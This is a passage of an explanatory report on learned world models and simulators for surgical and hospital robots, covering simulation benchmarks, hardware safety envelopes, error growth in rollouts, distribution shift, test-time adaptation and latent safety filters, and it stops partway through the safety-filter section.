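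Cosmos-H-Dreams is the most interactive of the learned simulators. It starts from one image of a table-top stitching task on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, then generates video in response to commands from a person or a policy. It produces about 160 frames per second on one graphics processor. NVIDIA wants new benchmarks that measure, among other things, where the tool tip ends up, whether the scene stays still when the robot does, and how much long simulations drift. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026) already compares the success rates of policies in the simulator with those on the real robot.

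Some manufacturers have begun to use these tools. According to NVIDIA, XCath, which develops robots for procedures inside blood vessels, is using NVIDIA's framework to train policies, and Johnson & Johnson MedTech is building simulations in which its Monarch robot has to find kidney stones. CMR Surgical (2026) adapted Cosmos-H-Dreams to its Versius Plus robot and demonstrated it to surgeons in July. The company says the simulation is only for research and demonstration and is not part of the system that American regulators have cleared.

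Developers can also combine the two methods in one simulation. NVIDIA's *Using Simulation to Build Robotic Systems for Hospital Automation* (2026) describes Project Rheo, a simulated hospital in which a physics simulator handles the movements and a generative model can vary how the scene looks. This limits the errors that the generative model can introduce. It may render a tray unrealistically and confuse the robot's vision, but it can't let the gripper pass through the tray.

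### The simulated operating rooms at Johns Hopkins

Mathias Unberath's group at Johns Hopkins University builds simulated replicas of real operating rooms. In November 2026 he presented a humanoid robot that clears up after surgery. The group tried variations of the task in a replica before running the software on a robot in a mock operating room. "You can roll out the system there safely because it's fully in simulation," Unberath said of the replica, as quoted in Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026). He argued that a machine that chooses its own actions needs testing across the range of rooms and situations it may meet, whereas checking precision and repeatability covers much of what is needed for a machine that carries out a fixed plan.

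*TwinOR* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group makes such replicas. Someone films the empty room for about 20 minutes with a handheld camera, and a neural network turns the video into a three-dimensional model, with an average error of 14 millimetres in one room and 23 in another. Four stereo cameras on the walls then record a procedure, and other networks reconstruct the movements of staff and equipment. The reconstructed equipment is, on average, about 9 centimetres from its true position. The replicas omit small instruments and soft tissue, so they would not be useful for training a robot arm to hand over a scalpel.

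The learned parts of the replicas reconstruct what was there but don't predict what a robot's action will cause, so the replicas are not world models in the sense used here. In the clearing-up experiments, MuJoCo, a conventional physics engine, calculated the results of the robot's movements. The robot's own software relied heavily on learning, with networks to recognise objects, suggest grasps and control its body, and a large language model to plan the task.

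Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ActOR*, used two simulated rooms to compare a robot that could retry or replan with one that stopped at the first failure it noticed. They also introduced faults deliberately, giving both versions the same fault in the same layout:

| Fault | Success with retrying and replanning | Success when stopping at first failure |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 50 of 60 | 28 of 60 |
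| Robot stops 1–2 metres short | 15 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Object moves at least half a metre | 11 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| First grasp is 5–8 centimetres off | 5 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

This is a good use of simulation, because repeating 120 faulty trials on a physical humanoid, with every object in the same place for both versions, would take a long time and probably break things. The trials also revealed a weakness the team can work on, since even the better version seldom recovered from a bad grasp. But the researchers assumed nobody else would be in the room, so the trials can't show whether the robot would avoid a nurse who walked in.

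The physical robot then had to find a bottle and put it in a waste bin, and it succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, or 70%. In the comparable simulated condition, where the robot also couldn't see every target at the start, it had succeeded in 80%. The success rates were close, but the causes of failure were different. Only one of the 12 simulated failures came from perception, compared with five of the six physical ones, in which the robot's software missed the bottle or mistook it for something else. A team with only the simulated results would therefore have worked on the robot's grip instead of its perception. The comparison is rough, because the rooms and tasks differed and there were only 20 physical trials. Still, the same recognition software ran in both settings, so the simulated objects may have been easier to recognise.

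## The case for not resting safety on learned predictions

A planner on the device and a simulator in the laboratory both rely on a learned model to predict correctly what happens next. Control engineers want safety limits that hold even when the model is wrong. Some robot builders see no need for an explicit predictor, and some medical reviewers warn that a realistic-looking prediction can still be wrong about the patient.

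### A limit that holds when the model is wrong

In control engineering, a guarantee is a conclusion that follows from an equation and some bounds. Take the arm that hands instruments to a nurse, again with a limit of 20 newtons on the nurse's hand. The worst case is a collision that traps the hand against a table, so that it can't give way. Engineers can treat the padding on the gripper as a spring that has to absorb the arm's motion and the continuing push of its motors. This gives

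peak force = F + √(F² + k × m × v²)

where F is the push of the motors, k the stiffness of the padding, m the arm's moving mass and v its speed. In an invented example, the moving mass is 4 kilograms, the padding's stiffness is 2,500 newtons per metre, the motors push with at most 7.5 newtons and the arm moves at no more than 0.1 metres per second. The peak force is then 7.5 + √(56.25 + 100) = 20 newtons.

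Engineers can enforce the limits on push and speed without the learned model. One circuit limits the motors' force by capping their current. Another circuit, with its own sensor, cuts the power and applies the brakes before the arm exceeds its speed limit. The planner runs on a different computer and can't change either setting. Such limits form a safety envelope, within which the model still determines when the arm advances and by which path. If the model wrongly predicts that the nurse's hand will stay still, the handover may fail and the arm may push the nurse, but with no more than 20 newtons of force.

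The guarantee holds only within its bounds. If the nurse's hand moves towards the arm at 0.1 metres per second, the closing speed doubles and the peak force rises to about 29 newtons. The speed limit also protects against bumps but not cuts, because a scalpel goes through a glove with far less force, so the designers would have to put blades in a holder. At this limit, the arm takes five seconds to travel half a metre. A hospital that finds this too slow may want to raise the limit because the model usually predicts the hand correctly, but then the nurse's safety would depend on the predictions again.

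Safe limits are harder to set for an insulin pump. Its maker can cap the dose per hour, but a cap high enough to cover a large meal may also allow a dose that is dangerous for someone asleep.

A robot's shape also affects how safe it is. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built vacuum cleaners and factory robots, advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-sized walking robot. Brooks explains in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy to keep its balance. If it falls anyway, that energy goes into fast-moving metal legs. As with an exoskeleton, cutting the power is not a safe way to stop it.

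### Goldberg's case for conventional engineering

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, defends building robots on known equations from geometry and physics in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). He argues that engineers can fully understand these methods and that they are "often guaranteed to perform reliably". The methods divide a robot's software into modules that engineers can test, repair or replace separately. If an arm drops a clamp, for instance, engineers can find out whether the vision module misjudged the clamp's position or the grip controller squeezed too lightly.

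Goldberg doubts that learning alone will soon produce reliable robots, because there is too little data. By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest dataset combining video with robot commands held about one year of recordings. He doesn't object to planning with a model, since his list of conventional methods includes model predictive control, which is also the basis of LeCun's proposal.

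Goldberg recommends starting with robots that combine learning and conventional engineering, and letting them collect data as they work. His example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people then step in. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, but a surgical team would be unlikely to accept a robot that dropped scalpels that often. Goldberg is mainly concerned with commercial reliability, and he expects purely learned systems to win eventually. His argument supports conventional engineering for the next few years, but it doesn't show that learned predictions can never be the basis for a safety claim.

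An obvious reply is that hand-written models are wrong as well. *On the use of simulation in robotics* (Choi, Crump and colleagues, 2020) summarised a workshop where specialists said that robot simulators barely handled uncertainty, were tedious to calibrate and had trouble with interaction between robots and people. Goldberg himself says that simulators get contact wrong because friction and tiny deformations are so hard to measure, and that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

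This reply works better against hand-written simulators than against the envelope, which needs only upper bounds. Engineers can weigh the arm and test the padding, and they don't have to know what the nurse will do, provided the hand's speed stays within the assumed range. The reply is stronger for robots that work inside the body, because nobody can choose how stiff an artery is, and a push that one patient's tissue tolerates may tear another's. A limit low enough for the weakest tissue might stop the robot from doing the operation.

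### Robots without an explicit predictor

Other robot builders train a policy directly on recordings of people operating robots, then improve it through practice on real tasks. The usual design is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Sergey Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5, the policy that did about twice as well as RoboJEPA at picking up and placing objects. He explained his view in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

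Levine argued that training a model to predict everything in a video provides no way to determine what matters. Someone who films a street could spend decades modeling the physics of the clouds without ever modeling the pedestrians. A robot with a task learns to focus on what the task requires. LeCun makes a similar argument for joint-embedding models, so this argument counts mostly against models that generate video.

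Levine also argues that experience a system generates for itself adds no new information about the world. A robot can practice in a simulator, but any information the simulator contains about how slippery forceps behave had to come from real forceps. When judging what a system can do, he therefore considers it "kind of irrelevant" whether the system simulates the future or uses another method.

Levine does accept that good decisions require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A robot could make that comparison with a value function, a network that estimates how well things will go after a given action. The choice between a value function and a world model matters more for safety than his remark suggests. An engineer can't tell from a low value whether the predicted problem is a slow delivery or a cut hand, but can check a world model's predicted force against a limit.

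Direct policies have practical advantages. Patel put the response time of Levine's model at about a tenth of a second, far faster than planning with V-JEPA 2-AC. Direct policies can also recover from mishaps in ways nobody planned. One of the company's robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts, folded one, and threw the other back in the bin when it got in the way, which Levine's team had not expected. Such recoveries could make a robot safer but also harder to control.

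Evidence on which design copes better with change is mixed. *OpenWAM* (2026) compares direct policies (vision-language-action models) with world-action models, which predict future observations and actions together, and reports no substantial overall gap. The world-action models did better in conditions like those in their training data, and the direct policies did better in unfamiliar ones, though enough varied data could make up for either weakness. According to Xia, in *Would "The Great Parallel" for Embodied AI Come True?*, Physical Intelligence once bet that world models would generalise much better, until its direct policy caught up as more data came in.

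Direct policies are still vulnerable to distribution shift. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists results from a simulated test in which π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence policy, succeeded 81.4% of the time when the background changed, but only 13.8% when the camera changed and 6.0% when the robot changed. The newer π0.5 did much better, succeeding 85.7% of the time overall. In an operating room, somebody may nudge the camera between patients, so even with π0.5, other safeguards would have many failures to catch.

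A direct policy also leaves less to inspect after a failure. Levine says that his company's model may write out intermediate steps, such as picking up a dish, before the robot moves. These steps describe the planned actions but not the expected force or the chance of breaking the dish. In simulation, *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that world-action models often disturbed nearby objects less than direct policies did, which would matter on a crowded instrument tray. Explicit prediction may be the reason, but the models also differed in other ways.

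In his 2026 talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine proposed that robots improve on the job by learning from their own experience. A surgical robot can't make mistakes on patients while it learns, the way a laundry robot can ruin some shirts. Tests done before installation also stop being valid if the robot's policy keeps changing.

### What cameras leave out

Brooks's main argument counts against both world models and direct policies when they learn mostly from video. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could see just as well. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Robots have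 nothing comparable, and people who operate them by remote control feel little or none of the force, so recordings of their work contain little information about how hard to grip.

In the handover, a camera may show the same picture whether the gripper holds the forceps firmly or is about to drop them. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained without force readings, so a planner built on such a model can't reliably enforce a 20-newton limit.

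Language models learned to write from a vast record of text, but no comparable record of touch exists for robots to learn from. One of Brooks's readers objected that robots might still become dexterous from vision alone, since language models became fluent without any senses, and that is possible. Brooks points to academic groups that have begun to record touch, and expects progress to take more than ten years.

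More data may narrow the gap sooner than the sceptics expect. The robot company Generalist (2026) reports more than half a million hours of physical interaction data, or about 57 years, which is far more than the single year in Goldberg's estimate if the two kinds of data are comparable. But more hours help with grip only if they include force measurements. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) also argues that larger policies and more demonstrations will not be enough without better ways to turn unstructured recordings into training data for robots.

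### Realistic rollouts and real patients

In medicine too, the main worry is that realistic images can hide errors. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, distinguish errors of appearance, such as blurred texture, from errors about how things change, such as an untreated tumour that shrinks on screen. They conclude that testers should judge a model by the decisions it leads to.

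They also point out that the body has no equivalent of the explicit laws of motion that engineers use for a rigid robot arm. They propose biological constraints instead, such as viable ranges for blood pressure and known rules for how drugs act. These would catch some absurd predictions, but they are weaker than physical laws. A rule that tumours never shrink without treatment would sometimes be wrong, because doctors have documented rare cases in which they did. And if designers set the permitted range for blood pressure too narrowly, the model couldn't predict the collapse it is supposed to help prevent.

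If realism is poor evidence, developers have to compare the model's predictions with what happens to patients. For a model that recommends insulin doses, interventional evidence would come from people whose doses researchers varied, for example by random assignment. Old records are a weaker test, because doctors choose doses for reasons that also affect the outcome. Prospective evidence would come from patients treated after the developers fixed the model and wrote down what would count as failure, so that they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

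Supporters of world models can answer that trials are slow and that nobody can try every dose on every patient. A model can help decide which treatments are worth a trial. Chen and Zhu go further and call world models a prerequisite for autonomous decisions in medicine. The limits of trials are a good reason to build the models and use them to plan trials, but a model's rollout doesn't replace a trial's result.

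### The disputed questions

The disagreements come down to these questions:

- How quickly do a model's predictions go wrong when the room, the equipment or the patient differs from the training data?
- Can a run-time check detect a wrong prediction early enough to prevent harm?
- If a policy passes its tests inside a world model, how well will it perform on hardware?
- How strong is the evidence from medical robots and wearables, and how much of it comes from patients?
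- Is the body predictable enough for a wearable device to act on its predictions?
- What kind of evidence, and how much of it, would show that harm stays below an acceptable rate?

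## How prediction errors grow, and what happens when conditions change

A model that predicts almost perfectly a tenth of a second ahead can be badly wrong five seconds ahead, because each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one. How fast the error grows depends on how much error the model adds at each step and whether the environment damps or magnifies small differences.

### How a small error grows

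Suppose a model predicts the gripper position of the arm that hands instruments to a nurse, in steps of a tenth of a second. Let e be the largest error the model can add in one step. Let L be the sensitivity, the factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two starting positions. For example, if a difference of 1 millimetre grows to 1.1 millimetres in one step, L is 1.1.

Now let d_k be the gap between the predicted and the true position after k steps. In the next step, the environment multiplies this gap by at most L, and the model adds at most e:

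d_(k+1) ≤ L × d_k + e

If the rollout starts from the true position, the gap is at most e after one step, e(1 + L) after two and e(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps,

d_H ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

With an error of 0.1 millimetres per step, this gives:

| Sensitivity L | Largest gap after 10 steps (1 second) | Largest gap after 50 steps (5 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 mm | 1 mm |
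| 1 | 1 mm | 5 mm |
| 1.1 | 1.6 mm | 116 mm |

L is below 1 when something pulls the machine back on course, such as a motor controller that corrects the arm's position. It is about 1 when the arm moves freely, where an error persists but doesn't grow. It is above 1 when the system is unstable, as when a person starts to tip over in an exoskeleton. The person then behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and for a pendulum one metre long, a small error grows by a factor of about 1.4 every tenth of a second.

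The bound describes the worst case. If L is 1 and the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical gap after 50 steps is about 0.7 millimetres instead of 5. But a model with the wrong friction value tends to make the same error at every step, so its errors add up.

The bound can also make predictions seem more reliable than they are. Engineers usually measure e on recorded data, but the formula applies only if e holds at the states the rollout predicts, which may be unlike anything in the recordings. Contact can also turn a tiny difference into a large one in a single step. A clamp that clears the rim of the tray by a millimetre keeps moving, while one that catches the rim stops.

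*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) links a joint-embedding model's training error to its planning regret, which is how much worse the chosen plan is than the best available one. It also describes a trade-off in which a larger latent state can represent more of the scene but requires more data to learn well.

*Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) provides some evidence of growing errors from real video of a farm robot. In unfamiliar surroundings, a small model given distance information during training produced more accurate rollouts than the same kind of model without it, and the advantage grew with the length of the rollout. This fits the formula, in which lowering e reduces a rollout's error by more millimetres the longer it runs.

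Designers can also train the model on longer rollouts, as in RoboJEPA, so that it learns to handle its own earlier errors. Or they can have it predict the result of several actions at once, which requires fewer prediction steps but makes each one harder.

The most common remedy is to replan, as model predictive control does after each action. Each new rollout starts from a new image, which removes most of the old gap. With L at 1.1, a planner that replans often and looks only one second ahead has to tolerate a gap of 1.6 millimetres rather than 116, but it may miss a collision two seconds away.

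A new plan can also come too late. The fastest of the adapting planners that Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) tested in *AdaJEPA* took 0.27 seconds per plan on a data-centre processor. In that time, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 13.5 centimetres. Even fast replanning can't undo some actions, such as dropping a scalpel. A new image helps only if it shows the error. If the tray still hides the nurse's fingers, the next rollout starts from the same mistake.

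### Changed appearance, changed dynamics and new situations

When conditions differ from the training data, e can rise at every step. The kind of change affects which part of the model fails:

- The appearance may change, for example because the hospital has bought blue gloves. Everything moves as before, but the encoder may compute the wrong latent state.
- The dynamics may change, because a floor is slippery, a patient's tissue is stiffer or a motor has worn. The scene can look the same while the dynamics network predicts the wrong results.
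- The situation may be new, as when two nurses reach for the same clamp. Either part may then fail, or both.

A change of colour causes some of the largest drops in performance that researchers have measured, even though it doesn't affect how objects move. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built *stable-worldmodel*, a set of simulated tests in which researchers can vary colours, shapes and physics separately. In one task, Push-T, a simulated robot pushes an object into a target position. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), one model succeeded in 50.8% of attempts under normal conditions, about 12% after the robot changed colour and about 6% after the background did. Adding distracting squares to the scene sharply reduced the success rate of every model in the comparison.

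This is one of two preprints from May 2026 that people cite as evidence that joint-embedding models are still brittle. LeCun is a co-author, so the evidence doesn't come from opponents of his approach. However, the figures come from simulation, and nobody had independently replicated them when Tech Times reported them. The model in the example also started with a success rate of only 50.8%. Wang and colleagues measured rates of 68% to 91% for three frozen models on the ordinary version of Push-T, although their test settings may have differed. A better model might lose less, but the low starting point alone doesn't explain a drop to 6%.

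Maes and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks miss such failures because their conditions are close to the training data. A model can score well on them by relying on the background colour without learning how the object moves.

Changes in dynamics had a much smaller effect in experiments by Wang and colleagues than in another set of experiments. They cut the mass of an object moving through a simulated maze to a fifth of its original value. The success rate fell from 82.7% to 77.3% with one planning method and from 84% to 82% with another. They suspect that the model could infer the new physics from the three recent frames it received.

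*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested harsher changes, including altering the direction in which a command moved the robot, changing what happened on contact and delaying the robot's response. Across eight changes in four simulated tasks, a frozen model averaged 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that kept learning under the new dynamics reached 0.678, so much of the shortfall came from the change and not from the difficulty of the tasks. The maze planner may have performed better because a lighter object still moves in roughly the direction of the push.

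Wang and colleagues trained a model on 25 maze layouts and tested it on five new ones, where it reached the goal in 53.3% of attempts with one planning method and 49.3% with the other. Varied training data helped in another test, which involved pushing objects of unfamiliar shapes. An adapting model trained on 16,000 recordings spread over four shapes succeeded 51.9% of the time, compared with 45.8% when all the recordings showed the same shape. For a hospital robot, this suggests collecting recordings from many wards and nurses before collecting more from the same ones.

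None of these experiments involved tissue or a physical robot, so they can't tell a hospital how much accuracy a stiffer artery would cost.

### A proof and its conditions

The other May preprint, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026), is mainly mathematical. LeJEPA is a training method that teaches a network to give similar descriptions to related views, such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping the numbers in those descriptions in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The paper examines whether the resulting latent state contains the true quantities behind the images, such as positions and angles.

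They prove that it does if the true quantities are independent of one another, follow a Gaussian distribution that stays the same over time, and each change by a simple rule plus random noise. A perfectly trained network then recovers all of them, apart from a rotation or reflection, so engineers can compute each one as a weighted sum of the latent numbers. Within the broader class of worlds they consider, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which this guarantee holds. If training is slightly imperfect, the error in the recovered quantities is correspondingly small.

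A handover doesn't meet these conditions. The gripper and the nurse's hand approach each other, so their positions are not independent, and the distribution of those positions changes as the handover proceeds.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in such a latent state gives the same plan as planning with the true quantities, provided the planning objective stays the same when the latent state is rotated. A 20-newton force limit doesn't meet this condition, because it depends on one specific quantity. Engineers could use labelled examples to find where the latent state represents force, but they would then rely on that step as well as on the theorem.

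The preprint's experiment matters more for robots than its proof. The researchers trained the network on images of a simulated arm with two joints, then measured how much of the variation in the true joint angles could be explained by the network's latent state. Tech Times reports that the latent state explained about 95% of the variation when the training images covered the arm's positions evenly. It never explained more than 50% when the images came from a policy pursuing a goal, because such a policy keeps returning to a narrow range of positions.

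Recordings of skilled staff probably have the same problem, since experts rarely put the arm in an awkward position. A robot that explored evenly would produce better data, but it would also make odd movements, which are hard to allow near people. Tech Times suggests that narrow data may explain the brittleness in the benchmark, which is plausible, but neither preprint tests this. The proof also doesn't show that a model must fail when the proof's conditions aren't met, and V-JEPA 2-AC picked up cups without any such guarantee.

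### When a search finds the model's mistakes

A planner's search tends to find any action that the model greatly overrates. In this invented example, the arm can take five paths to the nurse's palm:

| Path | True value | Predicted value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the tray, slowly | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Around the tray, fast | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Over the tray, slowly | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Over the tray, fast | 5 | 3 | −2 |
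| Behind the tray, fast | 2 | 9 | +7 |

The predicted and true values both average 5.6, so the model seems unbiased. But the planner sends the arm behind the tray, where the nurse's fingers are. If it had compared only the other four paths, it would have chosen the best one.

Comparing more actions makes this problem worse. Suppose the model badly overrates one action in a thousand. If a planner chooses actions independently, the chance that at least one is overrated rises from about 0.5% with five actions to about 55% with 800, the number that V-JEPA 2-AC's planner sampled. Planners of this type then sample again near the highest-scoring actions, which may well be the overrated ones.

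In 2019, Janner and colleagues proposed reducing this problem by training policies on short model rollouts that start from real recorded states, which gives the policy less room to drift to places where the model is wrong. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, make the policy pessimistic. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model's epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to missing knowledge or data) is high. MOReL treats an action as ending the task with a poor score if the model has too little data about that action.

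In the table, a penalty of 5 points for the poorly recorded path behind the tray would reduce its predicted value to 4, and the planner would choose the slow path around the tray. The penalty only works if the uncertainty estimate is good. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but networks that learned from the same recordings can all make the same mistake. Chen and Zhu list newer methods with the same aim, including WM-VAE, which penalises plans that lead to states unlike the training data.

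Latent models have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues changed the dynamics of their simulated tasks, then made one plan with the frozen model and another with a model that had adapted to the change. The frozen model predicted a better score for its own plan, but the adapted model's plan did better when the researchers ran both. Both planners used the same scoring network, so the wrong ranking came from the predicted movements. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

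A hospital can't use a model's average prediction error to decide whether a particular plan is safe, even if that average is low. In the *stable-worldmodel* tests, according to Tech Times, the prediction errors of successful and failed plans overlapped heavily. Reducing the average error may still improve planning overall, as it did for Zhang's team.

### Familiar answers to unfamiliar scenes

A model given unfamiliar input may predict a familiar scene, with no visible sign that anything is wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a decoder to produce images from their model. When the real block was red, the image sometimes showed a grey one, as in the training data. When the object had a new shape, the image could show a similar shape from training.

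The decoder may be partly responsible, because it was also trained only on familiar scenes and may have been unable to produce images of anything else. Either way, the images can mislead someone who relies on them to check the model. Suppose a hospital buys clamps with longer handles, but the decoded image shows the old clamp reaching the nurse's palm. The image would not show that the new handle is about to hit the tray.

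Models that generate video make similar errors about physics. According to *WorldBench* (2026), leading models, including NVIDIA's Cosmos, often show a ball following a realistic curve but with the wrong acceleration. If a model's gravity were 7 metres per second squared instead of 9.8, it would predict that a scalpel takes 0.53 seconds to fall one metre, when it takes 0.45. A planner using that prediction would overestimate the available time by 0.08 seconds, enough for a gripper moving at half a metre per second to travel 4 centimetres.

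The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* describes a Tsinghua University test of about 400 cases. Given a picture of an apple on a branch and told to make the apple drop, a generator may produce a smooth, well-lit video in which it flies upward. Commercial systems scored about twice as high as open-source ones on reasoning. These were general video generators, and many of the cases tested logic or social knowledge, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model trained on robot commands would perform. They do support the warning that realistic-looking video is poor evidence of accurate physics.

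One remedy is to build known physics into the model. Chen and Zhu describe PIN-WM, which includes the equations for rigid objects and learns only quantities such as mass and friction. RoboScape learns to predict depth and the movement of selected points along with the video, so each constrains the others. Building in physics should help more with rigid tools than with soft tissue, which differs from patient to patient.

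### Letting the model adapt while in use

LeCun and others reply that a model can be updated after training ends. *AdaJEPA*, by Ying Wang, Oumayma Bounou, LeCun and Mengye Ren, adds one step to model predictive control. After each action, the software compares the predicted latent state with the one computed from the new image, and slightly adjusts the model to reduce the difference before planning again. This step needs no human labels, because the new image provides the correct answer. Wang and LeCun list AMI Labs as an affiliation alongside New York University.

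The method normally adjusts only the last layers of the encoder and the dynamics network, using the five most recent observations. In another version, the team adjusted the first layer of the dynamics network instead of its last. These are the success rates in the simulated mazes with one of the two planning methods:

| Condition | Frozen model | Last layers adapt | First layer of dynamics network adapts |
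|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar maze and physics | 82.7% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Mass cut to a fifth | 77.3% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Damping raised twentyfold | 77.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| New maze layouts | 53.3% | 66.0% | 78.7% |

The improvement in new layouts is large, but the improvements under changed physics are small compared with the variation between repeated tests, so they could be partly chance. Adaptation helped most when training data was scarce. With 1,000 recordings of a single shape, it raised success at pushing that shape from 28.1% to 60.8%. A frozen model with 16 times as many recordings reached 43.5%. Adaptation added no more than 0.03 seconds to each plan.

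Adaptation helped less with some colour changes. The gains were modest when the team made the movable block or the fixed target red, probably because the model used colour to tell the two apart. The best layer to adapt also depended on the type of change, which engineers may not know in advance.

Wang and colleagues call their method "safe to apply in-distribution", meaning that it doesn't reduce success under familiar conditions. They didn't measure collisions, excessive force or injuries, so the claim has little bearing on safety around people.

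AdaJEPA returns to the original model at the start of each episode. Zhang and colleagues, at the Honda Research Institute and Johns Hopkins University, let their model keep what it learns from one episode to the next. It adapts only the dynamics network and draws on a growing store of past experience. Over 500 episodes, this cut prediction error by 83% on average. On six of the eight changes, the best planning score nearly matched or slightly exceeded that of a model trained from the start on 3,000 episodes under the new dynamics.

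But 500 episodes is a lot of practice when the early attempts go badly. Both methods learn from an action only after the robot has carried it out, so they can reduce later mistakes but not the first one. That may be acceptable when a robot misjudges how far a box will slide, but it is much less acceptable when a robot arm learns that an artery is stiffer than usual by pushing on it too hard.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

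When a robot keeps learning after installation, the tests done beforehand no longer cover its adapted model, and two initially identical arms will differ after a week in different hospitals. An update can improve predictions in common cases while making them worse in rare ones. For example, an arm that hands over forceps for a month may become less accurate with scalpels, and staff will not notice until a surgeon asks for a scalpel.

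Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that lasting updates to the model may worsen its predictions for conditions it handled before. They studied a single change that stayed in place and didn't test a return to the original dynamics. Hospitals need that test because a sterile cover may stiffen a robot arm's movements in the morning and come off in the afternoon.

Resetting the model between episodes, as AdaJEPA does, limits this problem. In its main tests, each episode allowed at most 20 plans, with one small update after each action. Testers can examine the starting model and the update rule together, over many episodes and kinds of change. However, resetting also discards useful learning. In a matched comparison by Zhang's team, keeping the adapted network between episodes raised the best score from 0.289 to 0.729. Designers must therefore choose between a model that learns more and one that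 stays closer to the version they tested.

Adaptation can also correct the wrong thing. If somebody knocks the camera, a system that can adjust only its dynamics network may learn false physics to account for the shifted image. If a motor is wearing out, the model may compensate so well that nobody repairs the motor until it fails. Chen and Zhu warn that a model learning from its own rollouts can reinforce its errors until it predicts physically impossible events. They add that a medical model trained on biased records could strengthen the bias in the same way, for example by predicting worse outcomes for patients from underrepresented groups. AdaJEPA and JEPA-TTT learn from real observations, which should protect them from the worst of these effects, but only to the extent that the observations are accurate and varied.

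A more cautious design would collect data on the device, update the model elsewhere, repeat all the tests, and install the new version after getting any regulatory approval required. This would be too slow to help the patient being operated on. For changes that can't wait, designers could let the model adapt within limits enforced independently of it, such as by the separate circuits that cap the arm's force and speed.

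## Whether a run-time check can catch a wrong prediction in time

A model that adapts in use learns from a wrong prediction only after the robot has acted on it. A safety filter checks each proposed action before the robot takes it and replaces the dangerous ones. The filter has to detect danger while the robot can still avoid it, and it usually depends on a learned model that may be wrong in the same situations as the planner's model.

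### From recognising a failure to foreseeing it

Suppose a robot arm that hands instruments to a nurse must not drop a clamp. A check that detects the clamp on the floor comes too late. Even a correct prediction one step ahead may be too late, because the clamp may already have slipped too far for any gripper movement to save it. The check therefore has to recognise when failure has become unavoidable.

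Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that learns this from a world model's rollouts. They call it a latent safety filter, because it works on latent states. It adds three learned parts to the world model:

- The failure classifier gives each latent state z a score l(z), which is negative if a failure has happened and positive otherwise. It learns from images that people have labelled.
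- The value function V(z) estimates the lowest score the robot will reach from z if it does its best to avoid failure.
- The fallback policy chooses the action that leads to the highest value.

The value function satisfies the equation

V(z) = min( l(z), max over actions of V(next z) )

The "max" is there because the robot can choose its best action, and the "min" ensures that a good ending can't make up for a failure along the way. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. These invented scores show how it works in the handover:

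| Situation | l | What can happen next | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp in the nurse's palm | 0.8 | It stays there | 0.8 |
| Clamp on the floor | −1 | It stays there | −1 |
| Clamp slipping | 0.4 | It falls, whatever the arm does | min(0.4, −1) = −1 |
| Clamp held firmly | 1 | It slips if the arm swings fast, and reaches the palm if the arm moves slowly | min(1, max(−1, 0.8)) = 0.8 |

The classifier alone would label the slipping clamp as safe, since nothing has fallen yet, but the value function gives it −1. If the planner proposes a fast swing, the filter predicts the slipping clamp and, because its value is below the threshold, substitutes the slow movement. Engineers usually set the threshold a little above zero to allow for small errors.

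Nobody can calculate V exactly for a latent state of several hundred numbers, so researchers use reinforcement learning on the world model's rollouts to train a network that approximates it.

In one of Nakamura's simulated tests, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against collisions would not have helped. In one failed attempt, the value function flagged a failure at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged it only at step 28, after they had fallen. Across 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of attempts in which a red block fell from 36% to 20%.

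The team also tested the filter on a real arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained one policy to lift the bag by the wrong end, and it often spilled about 85% of the sweets. With the filter, some attempts still ended in a spill, but only one of those lost 5% or more of the sweets. The training data included 150 recordings of spills, and surgical injuries would be much harder to record.

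### What has to be right

A latent safety filter prevents a failure only if several things are true at once:

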